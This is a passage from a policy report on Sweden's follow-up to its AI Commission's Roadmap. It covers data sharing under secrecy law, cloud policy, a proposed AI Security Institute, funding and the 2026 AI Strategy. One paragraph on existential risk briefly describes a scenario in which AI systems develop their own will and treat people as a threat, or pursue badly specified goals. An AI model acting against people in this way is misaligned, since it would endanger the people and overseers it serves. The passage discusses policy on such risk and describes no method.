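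In 2026 the agencies planned to open a web portal, between one and five finished services for up to ten pilot users, and a lab for up to five. Between 70 and 100 bodies could be using the finished services by the end of 2028. Bodies that develop their own services could start running them in the workshop on a trial basis in early 2028, and the workshop's support for this would be complete from 2029. The agencies plan to finish the build-up in 2030, with 110 to 160 full-time staff over the period. Sweden has 290 municipalities, besides its regions and state agencies, so the workshop would reach only a minority of public bodies by the end of 2028 even if it were built on schedule. The number of pilot users that had joined by early December 2026 is unconfirmed.

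The agencies warned that technology alone would not be enough. In a 2024 survey, Digg found that state agencies generally had poorly developed data management. When the union Akavia asked the 30 largest agencies about their use of AI, only seven said they had offered employees training in it.

### Secrecy between authorities

A masking service works on a municipality's own documents. Many other uses that the AI Commission hoped for need data from several authorities, and the secrecy act is a greater obstacle to those. Its main rule is that an authority may not give secret information to another authority, or even to an independent branch of its own organisation, unless a statute specifically allows it.

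Lawmakers have added so many exceptions that the commission described the result as a patchwork. Many of these exceptions apply case by case, so an official can obtain data about one person in one matter. But an AI model that looks for patterns of fraud needs data on many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

The commission wanted the government to investigate reversing the rule that secrecy protecting individuals normally applies between authorities. Such secrecy would then apply between them only in exceptions specified by law. An inquiry in September 2024 (SOU 2024:63) had also considered this the best solution, but its mandate did not allow it to propose the change. It instead proposed a general exception that would let authorities share secret information when another authority needs it to prevent, detect or investigate fraud and rule-breaking, or to handle its cases.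 The proposal excluded healthcare data, and the commission asked the government to consider including them, for instance to improve diagnoses.

Precision medicine is the best argument for more data sharing, because the benefit goes to patients and the data stay within healthcare. Doctors use AI to compare a patient's genes with those of many others, but the Patient Data Act does not expressly allow staff to look at one patient's data to treat another.

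The case for sharing data is weaker when the data move from welfare to law enforcement. The commission suggested combining data from the justice system with data from social services, the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. It also suggested that predictive algorithms could help social services decide whom to prioritise to prevent crime. People often give information to social services because they need help and have little choice. If they expect the police to see it, some may stay away. Errors could also spread further. The Roadmap itself mentions the algorithm Gothenburg used to assign children to schools in 2020, which measured distance in a straight line even though a river divides the city.

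A reversed rule might also do less for AI than the commission hoped. The GDPR would still require a legal basis and a specific purpose for each use of personal data, and the Swedish constitution requires a law for certain intrusions on privacy. Authorities would have fewer rules to check before sharing information, but they would not have a general right to pool it.

The government's action plan lists no inquiry into the reversed rule under its headings on law and data. In *Offentlighet, sekretess och integritet*, parliament's Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) recommended rejecting all the motions before it on secrecy and privacy, partly because inquiries were under way. Some concerned information exchange between authorities and municipalities. It is unconfirmed whether the narrower exception from SOU 2024:63 has become law.

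There has been more progress on healthcare. A government inquiry has proposed a national digital infrastructure for sharing data in care. The inquiry was due to propose in 2026 how to use the same data for research and innovation, as a new EU regulation requires.

### Personal data and the data steward

In addition to the GDPR, many Swedish authorities have their own statutes listing which personal data they may process and for what purposes. The commission thought these lists too rigid, because some authorities need a decision by parliament before they can process a new kind of data. It wanted the government to modernise the statutes and then investigate replacing them with one framework law. It also wanted a review of whether Swedish courts and authorities interpret the GDPR more strictly than those in other EU countries. Many people had told the commission that they do, but it made no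 comparison of its own, so a review was a sensible first step.

| Proposal | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Framework law on personal data | None listed under law or data in the action plan |
| Review of how Sweden applies the GDPR | None listed under law or data in the action plan |
| Legal requirement for modern data management, with a data plan for each public body | Act on interoperability announced for 2026 |
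| Data steward at Statistics Sweden, SEK 4 million a year | Funding raised, assignment planned |
| Review of fees for public data | Free geographical data, funded before the Roadmap |
| Clearer rules on cloud services | Policy, guidance and an inquiry |

The data steward is a guidance function that would help public bodies manage and organise their data and tell researchers and companies where to find them. The government has increased Statistics Sweden's funding for this and intends to ask it and Digg to prepare the function together. This is close to what the commission wanted, but the proposal was modest. SEK 4 million pays for three or four people at the SEK 1.16 million a year that the workshop agencies budget per employee. They can give advice, but public bodies will have to do most of the work on their data themselves.

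The planned act on interoperability would set requirements for how public bodies share data, so that their systems can work together. An inquiry proposed such a law in December 2023, and the commission supported it. It is unconfirmed whether the government submitted its own proposal in 2026 as planned.

The government has also appointed an inquiry on privacy methods to help authorities share more data while maintaining data protection. The commission wanted research on several such methods, including federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own data without handing over the raw data. The workshop agencies plan to build privacy technology into their systems from the start. If it works well, authorities could learn from each other's data without exchanging it, which would reduce the need to reverse the secrecy rule.

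### Cloud services and public access

When the commission wrote its report, three American companies controlled two thirds of the European cloud market, while European companies had 2 per cent. Public bodies often need these services to use the latest AI tools, but many were unsure about the secrecy rules and whether they should give foreign companies control over important data. The commission proposed broadening the exception for technical processing and clarifying when public bodies can and should use the cloud.

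The government took a year and a half to respond with a cloud policy. In the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Regeringens arbete med en nationell molnpolicy*, the minister answered a question from MP Rashid Farivar about the delay and mentioned several meetings with Swedish and non-European suppliers. The ministry published *A cloud policy for Sweden* on 28 May 2026. The policy cites the commission's proposal and advises public bodies to assess the risks, avoid dependence on one supplier and keep more control over sensitive data, though they may still choose American companies.

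The policy gives public bodies common principles, but each body must still make its own assessment, which small municipalities already found difficult. A policy also cannot broaden the exception in the secrecy act. The Swedish Government's *Uppdrag till Post- och telestyrelsen att stödja tillämpningen av regeringens policy* (2026), issued the same day, instructs the telecoms regulator PTS to guide public bodies on how to balance efficiency and security. That guidance may help small municipalities more than the policy itself.

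On 3 September 2026 the Swedish government decided to hold an inquiry into a related problem, how the constitutional right to read official documents applies when public agencies use AI. *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026) sets out the terms of reference. When an official puts a text into an AI tool and gets a new one back, it is unclear which of the two the public may request. The Supreme Administrative Court has ruled that a document that a group at the National Audit Office worked on together in an external cloud service did not become public when it reached the service. There is no such guiding ruling on AI.

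The inquiry will describe how authorities use AI and cloud services and analyse which of the resulting texts and recordings count as official documents. It will also consider whether the law makes such use unnecessarily difficult. Its deadline is 15 November 2027, and it is not required to draft legislation. It is therefore unlikely to lead to a change in the law before 2028, more than three years after the Roadmap.

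### Security and AI risk

The AI Commission described AI as both a threat to Swedish security and a means of defending it. Hostile states could use it for disinformation and cyberattacks, criminals for fraud, and lone extremists for planning attacks. The police and armed forces could use it to analyse large amounts of data, and security staff to detect intrusions. The commission also pointed out that mistakes, system failures and similar causes, rather than attacks, accounted for seven out of ten IT incidents that organisations reported to the Civil Contingencies Agency in 2023.

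The commission's discussion of dependence on AI is more original. An emergency hospital can return to paper records if its systems fail, but an authority that uses AI to handle far more cases than its staff could by hand may not have that option. The commission therefore wanted contingency plans that focus on basic needs such as food, electricity and benefit payments, and laws that let authorities temporarily set aside ordinary procedures. The AI Workshop could increase this dependence, because many bodies would rely on two suppliers. The agencies' answer is to divide critical systems and expertise between themselves, so that a failure at one does not stop everything.

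The main new institution the commission proposed in this area was an AI Security Institute, an independent authority close to KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It would receive SEK 80 million in the first year, including a research fund of SEK 50 million, and SEK 30 million a year afterwards. The institute would study security risks from AI, write guidelines and publish an annual report. It could also host a testing laboratory and would cooperate with similar institutes in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan. Its mandate would explicitly include pointing out when a risk was imaginary or exaggerated.

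The commission had already formed a view on one such risk, existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In less than a page on the subject, it described a scenario in which AI systems develop a will of their own and see people as a threat. It accepted that society should take such concerns into account, but regretted that parts of the debate focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". It gave no estimate of the probability and no argument that it was low, although it wanted work on AI risks to rest on evidence. The scenario also leaves out many researchers' worry that capable systems could pursue badly specified goals, which would not require a will in any human sense. The commission would have done better to leave the question to the institute.

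The commission proposed SEK 50 million a year for Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre for cybersecurity research and education that opened at KTH in February 2024. The money would pay for a research department on AI and security, which could study how AI finds weaknesses in code or defends networks during an attack. Over ten years this would cost SEK 500 million, compared with SEK 350 million for the institute and its fund.

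The Swedish government's action plan lists neither the institute nor the Cybercampus grant under security and defence. The plan instead includes a proposed law that would let the police and the Security Service use real-time facial recognition in public places. The Defence Materiel Administration had until 22 April 2026 to report on how to protect sensitive technology from improper transfer. The Defence Research Agency's task of analysing the consequences of new technologies for defence, industry and research is closer to the institute's, but it covers far more than AI. It is unconfirmed whether the government has created an institute since February 2026.

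The government has also reorganised its cybersecurity work. The cloud policy states that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, would take over this work from the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency on 1 July 2026. The work includes advice to municipalities, which may help those that adopt AI. Research on the risks of AI models is a separate task, which the commission expected the EU's AI Office to carry out for the whole EU.

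## How the government funded and steered the follow-up

The government planned to spend about SEK 2.5 billion on AI and data from 2026 to 2030, roughly a fifth of the AI Commission's five-year request. The commission had wanted an AI strategy in 2025, and the government adopted one in February 2026. The government assigned two agencies to support the work, whereas the commission had wanted a task force at the Prime Minister's Office to drive it.

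### The commission's budget

The proposals in SOU 2025:12 add up to SEK 11.5 billion over five years and SEK 16.7 billion over ten.

| Area | Years 1–5, SEK million | Years 1–10, SEK million |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3,275 | 6,550 |
| Public sector | 2,205 | 2,265 |
| Skills | 2,112 | 2,197 |
| Computing power | 1,505 | 1,755 |
| International positions | 1,105 | 2,180 |
| Innovation | 540 | 580 |
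| Security | 450 | 850 |
| Leadership and governance | 175 | 175 |
| Twelve inquiries | 120 | 120 |
| Data | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 11,507 | 16,712 |

Research makes up almost two fifths of the ten-year total. Annual spending would fall from SEK 2.8 billion in the first year to about 1 billion in years six to ten. The commission expected fees to pay for the AI Workshop by then, and most of the money for skills and start-ups would have run out.

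The list's summary row gives 24 costed proposals, which is probably a mistake because the totals add up only with all 28. The commission's launch slides also give 28. They show SEK 4.0 billion for research over five years, compared with 3.3 billion in the list. The difference roughly equals the two grants for training and inference, which the commission may have counted as research.

Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024) gives a higher five-year cost of SEK 12.5 billion, presumably by multiplying its annual figure of about SEK 2.5 billion by five. The cost averages SEK 2.5 billion a year for the first three years but then drops to SEK 2 billion a year, so the correct total is about SEK 1 billion lower.

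These are gross costs. The commission expected AI to reduce agencies' need for grants but did not subtract any savings.

Some proposals also had no cost estimate. One was that ministries and agencies should take a more active part in EU negotiations on AI, although the commission wrote that they needed sufficient resources for this.

### Consultation and the spring deadline

At the launch, the commission asked the government to decide on 63 proposals in the amending budget for spring 2025 and to start the other 12 as inquiries. The first year would have cost almost SEK 2.8 billion, a large sum for an amending budget, which normally makes smaller corrections. Computer Weekly reported that Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, promised "prompt" action during 2025.

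The government started some work that spring. TechSverige's *AI race in government?* (2025) described a steady stream of AI announcements from different ministers. For instance, Slottner and the energy and business minister, Ebba Busch, had announced that the Agency for Economic and Regional Growth would investigate how AI could help simplify regulations. The amending budget gave the Agency for the Media its extra SEK 2 million a year. Statistics Sweden (SCB) noted in its consultation response that the government had also decided to fund the AI Workshop. The total for AI in that budget is unconfirmed, but the government did not make a decision on the commission's whole package.

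The consultation round ran from March to June. Several respondents supported the task force, including the business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv and Arbetsgivarverket, the Agency for Government Employers. Svenskt Näringsliv also said that proposals on patents and copyright for AI were missing. Ericsson, whose chief executive had advised the commission, welcomed the size of the request. Örebro University wanted the government to spread national initiatives across the country instead of concentrating them in the big cities.

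Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for government employees, was far more critical. It thought the commission lacked a basic understanding of the democratic values behind the Swedish administrative model. Under that model, agencies are independent, ministers may not direct their decisions in individual cases, and the constitution protects local self-government. This criticism seems too strong, because the task force was the only change the commission proposed to the organisation of the Government Offices (the ministries and the Prime Minister's Office). The commission otherwise relied on tools that governments already use, such as reporting requirements for agencies. ST also thought the commission should have used all the time it was given, because it had covered several questions only superficially. That is a better argument, since many of the proposals needed further inquiry.

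In *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses* (2025), published after the consultation closed, TechSverige called for the government to move faster and go from words to action. The consultation accounted for only part of the wait for the strategy. Before it, the commission spent ten weeks completing its impact assessment, and the government adopted the AI Strategy more than eight months after the last replies were due.

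In June, Slottner presented the inquiry on privacy methods. According to Finansdepartementet's *Integritetsbevarande metoder*, the inquiry will consider whether one or more agencies should provide shared technical services, and it will draft the necessary legislation. Here the government went further than the Roadmap, in which the commission had mainly asked for research and guidance.

### The task force and the AI secretariat

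The commission thought the Government Offices could not coordinate AI policy fast enough because responsibility was split between many ministries. The task force it proposed would cost SEK 35 million a year. A state secretary, the most senior political official below a minister, would lead the task force, which would include specialists in AI technology, data, law, security and international negotiation. State secretaries from different ministries would form a group around it, and the commission's members could serve as its scientific council. The government would review the arrangement after five years.

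In its consultation response, AI Sweden (2025) asked for permanent staff, a clear mandate and a separate budget. It warned that a new strategy would not be enough without a funded action plan and central leadership. This support is unsurprising, since AI Sweden's managing director had been a member of the commission, but the warning fits earlier experience. The government adopted a national approach to AI in 2018, and the commission pointed out that such documents are not binding.

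The nearest equivalent to the task force is an AI secretariat, listed among the reforms in Finansdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder vid pressträff 6 oktober 2025* (2025). Its staff, budget and powers are unconfirmed, and so is whether it belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. If it belongs to a single ministry instead, it would have less authority over the others. Neither the AI Strategy nor its action plan mentions the secretariat.

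| Proposal on leadership | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| AI strategy in 2025, based on the Roadmap | Strategy in February 2026, based on the Roadmap and the digitalisation strategy |
| Funding in spring 2025 | Some money that spring, a larger package in the Budget Bill for 2026 |
| Task force at the Prime Minister's Office | AI secretariat, details unconfirmed |
| Yearly report, indicators and separate accounts of AI spending | Yearly review, but no indicators or separate accounts in the strategy |
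| Pressure on public bodies to use AI | Tasks or reporting requirements on data and AI for more than 100 bodies |
| AI skills among leaders and ministry staff | No target for ministry staff in the action plan |

The requirements for public bodies match the commission's proposal most closely. The commission wanted every agency to report on its use of AI, because it thought giving them all the same task would send a clear signal. According to the Government of Sweden, 25 agencies reported in 2025 on how they used AI, how it had changed their work and what risks they saw.

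### Money requested and granted

On 26 November 2025, exactly a year after the commission presented the Roadmap, Slottner answered the parliamentary question from Rashid Farivar. Farivar had asked which of the 75 proposals the government had started or carried out, which it was still preparing and which it considered less urgent. Farivar's party, the Sweden Democrats, had negotiated the AI package in the Budget Bill for 2026 with the government.

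According to Finansdepartementet, Slottner's answer gave examples of measures under way, and he wrote that the ministries were working on many other issues. He did not name any proposal the government had rejected, so it is difficult to tell whether a proposal had been delayed or abandoned.

The package was worth SEK 479 million in 2026 and about SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030:

479 + (4 × 500) = SEK 2,479 million

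This is 22 per cent of the SEK 11,507 million that the commission requested for its first five years. The periods differ slightly because the commission wanted to start in 2025.

The comparison may understate the government's response, because the research bill has its own funding. Without research, the request is SEK 8,232 million, and the package covers 30 per cent of it. If the comparison instead counts the Research Council's excellence clusters, which provide at least SEK 100 million a year for AI, and that funding continues for five years, the government's total rises to almost SEK 3 billion, or 26 per cent of the whole request.

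It may also overstate the response. Slottner wrote only that several of the investments were in line with the commission's proposals. The package includes money for the National Archives to digitise material and for work on interoperability, but the commission had not requested a specific sum for either.

The AI Workshop receives SEK 200 million of the package in 2026, which leaves SEK 279 million for everything else. The commission's normal yearly amounts for the AI Factory and for Swedish participation in the EU's Digital Europe programme come to SEK 275 million. That would leave only SEK 4 million for healthcare, the National Library, the National Archives, the data steward and the sandbox, so some items must have received less than the commission wanted, or money from elsewhere.

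The commission had warned against adopting only some of its proposals, but with about a fifth to a third of the proposed funding, the government had to choose among them. Svanberg's and the opposition parties' later opinions of the result are unconfirmed.

The amounts for 2027 onwards were plans, and parliament sets the budget one year at a time. Sweden held a general election in September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the government formed afterwards kept the planned SEK 500 million in its 2027 budget or changed the AI Strategy.

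### Influence and money in the EU

The commission wanted SEK 2.2 billion over ten years for international work, three quarters of it for Digital Europe. This EU programme has a budget of €7.6 billion for 2021–2027 and pays half the cost of a project. Swedish applicants must secure the other half before they apply. The innovation agency Vinnova could not promise that half because it did not know how many projects the EU would approve and could commit money for only one year at a time.

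The commission proposed three solutions:

- SEK 160 million more a year for Swedish co-financing;
- a buffer fund of SEK 50 million, so that the state could promise money in advance;
- permission for Vinnova to commit money over several years, which the government had already proposed.

The commission calculated costs over ten years, but the programme ends in 2027, so the amounts after that depend on a successor programme. The government increased the yearly co-financing in the Budget Bill for 2026. The action plan does not give the amount or mention a buffer fund.

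Swedes were also underrepresented among European Commission officials, making up 2.0 per cent of them, while Sweden has 2.7 per cent of the EU's population. Having to cover the cost themselves discouraged Swedish ministries and agencies from lending officials to Brussels. The AI Commission wanted central funding, rising to SEK 10 million a year, to place more Swedes in the EU's AI Office and the department responsible for digital policy.

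Many people had told the AI Commission that Sweden had too little influence in the EU, but the AI Commission admitted that evidence was hard to find. Studies from the University of Gothenburg indicated that other countries liked to cooperate with Swedish negotiators. The case for more staff is still reasonable, since officials inside the European Commission can contribute to a proposal before it is published.

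The commission also wanted SEK 15 million a year for technical attachés in leading AI countries and SEK 30 million a year to compensate universities for indirect costs that EU grants do not cover. The action plan includes neither, nor the funding for staff in Brussels. The government instead supports a Nordic-Baltic AI centre with a coordinating office in Stockholm, which the commission had welcomed when it was still being planned. The government also intends to start Team Sweden AI, a group of Swedish organisations meant to strengthen the country's international position. It is unconfirmed whether the group has started work.

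The government and the commission agreed that EU rules should not hold back innovation. In the foreword to *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Slottner wrote that Swedish proposals had influenced the EU's package of simpler rules from late 2025, but they gave no example. The government had begun working on this before the Roadmap, through a council that tries to keep Swedish legislation from going beyond the EU's minimum requirements.

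### The AI Strategy and its action plan

In May 2025, the government adopted a broader digitalisation strategy for 2025–2030, which Slottner said built partly on the commission's conclusions. The AI Strategy followed in February 2026 and replaced the national approach from 2018. It aims for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations, to lead Europe in computing capacity and to be world-leading in the use of AI in public administration. The government would also like one of the EU's AI gigafactories in Sweden, if it can secure the financing and energy supply.

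The strategy differs from the Roadmap on existential risk. The commission regretted the attention paid to risks it saw as speculative, whereas the government wrote that people's concerns about such risks "need to be taken seriously". However, the practical response is modest, as the strategy recommends guidance and basic knowledge for individuals, and the action plan has no measure aimed specifically at existential risk.

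The action plan has just over 70 entries. The government says it adopted most of them in 2025 and that they address major parts of the commission's proposals. About a dozen describe something the government intended to do, and many have no deadline. Others are much older than the Roadmap, such as the regional development strategy for 2021–2030 and the 2021 instructions for the Psychological Defence Agency. The plan is therefore partly an inventory of existing policy, and the number of entries is a poor measure of how much of the Roadmap the government has carried out.

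Some entries correspond to proposals that cost nothing extra. The government has begun talks with companies that set up data centres, and in November 2025 it held round-table discussions on AI and energy with industry, researchers and agencies. Since 1 July 2025, owners and operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts have had to publish information on their energy performance. This should provide some of the statistics the commission wanted.

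The Agency for Digital Government (Digg) and the telecoms regulator PTS help implement the strategy. The government will review it every year together with the digitalisation strategy, and the OECD will include it in its own follow-up. These reviews provide regular checks, but the two agencies cannot settle disputes between ministries or make them act. The government had also decided to merge Digg and PTS, according to AI-kommissionen, and the merger could distract them from the AI work.

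### The top-ten goal

The government announced its strategy in *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top 10 ranking* (2026). The strategy does not specify which ranking it means or when Sweden should reach the top ten. The commission, by contrast, had set targets for 2030 in the Global AI Index, both overall and in each of its seven areas.

| Area | Rank, 2024 | Target, 2030 | Sweden's points, 2024 | Points needed for the target, 2024 |
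|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | 57 | Top 10 | 23 | 59 |
| Development | 30 | Top 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Infrastructure | 21 | Top 10 | 26 | 35 |
| Research | 19 | Top 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Commercialisation | 18 | Top 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Talent | 15 | Top 10 | 17 | 25 |
| Operating environment | 5 | Top 5 | 88 | 88 |
| Whole index | 25 | Top 10 | 16 | 24 |

These targets are demanding because Sweden would need more than twice as many points in four of the seven areas, and other countries are likely to improve as well. The AI Commission based the targets on its full package, including SEK 6.55 billion for research, so a government that funds only part of the package has less reason to expect to meet them.

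Government strategy is the area of the index where a country can most easily raise its score, since much of that score depends on having a strategy and formal arrangements around it. Sweden probably now meets several of the eight conditions that the commission listed from the index. Kristersson co-signed the strategy's foreword, the Budget Bill contains money for AI, and there is a yearly review. The form of the document also matters, because Switzerland's short AI strategy did not count as complete in the index.

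Sweden's latest confirmed position in the international ranking is 25th, from September 2024, and whether the strategy has raised it is unconfirmed. In the consultation round, SCB offered to develop indicators from official statistics and new data. These indicators could measure AI use in Swedish companies and public bodies more directly than an international ranking does.
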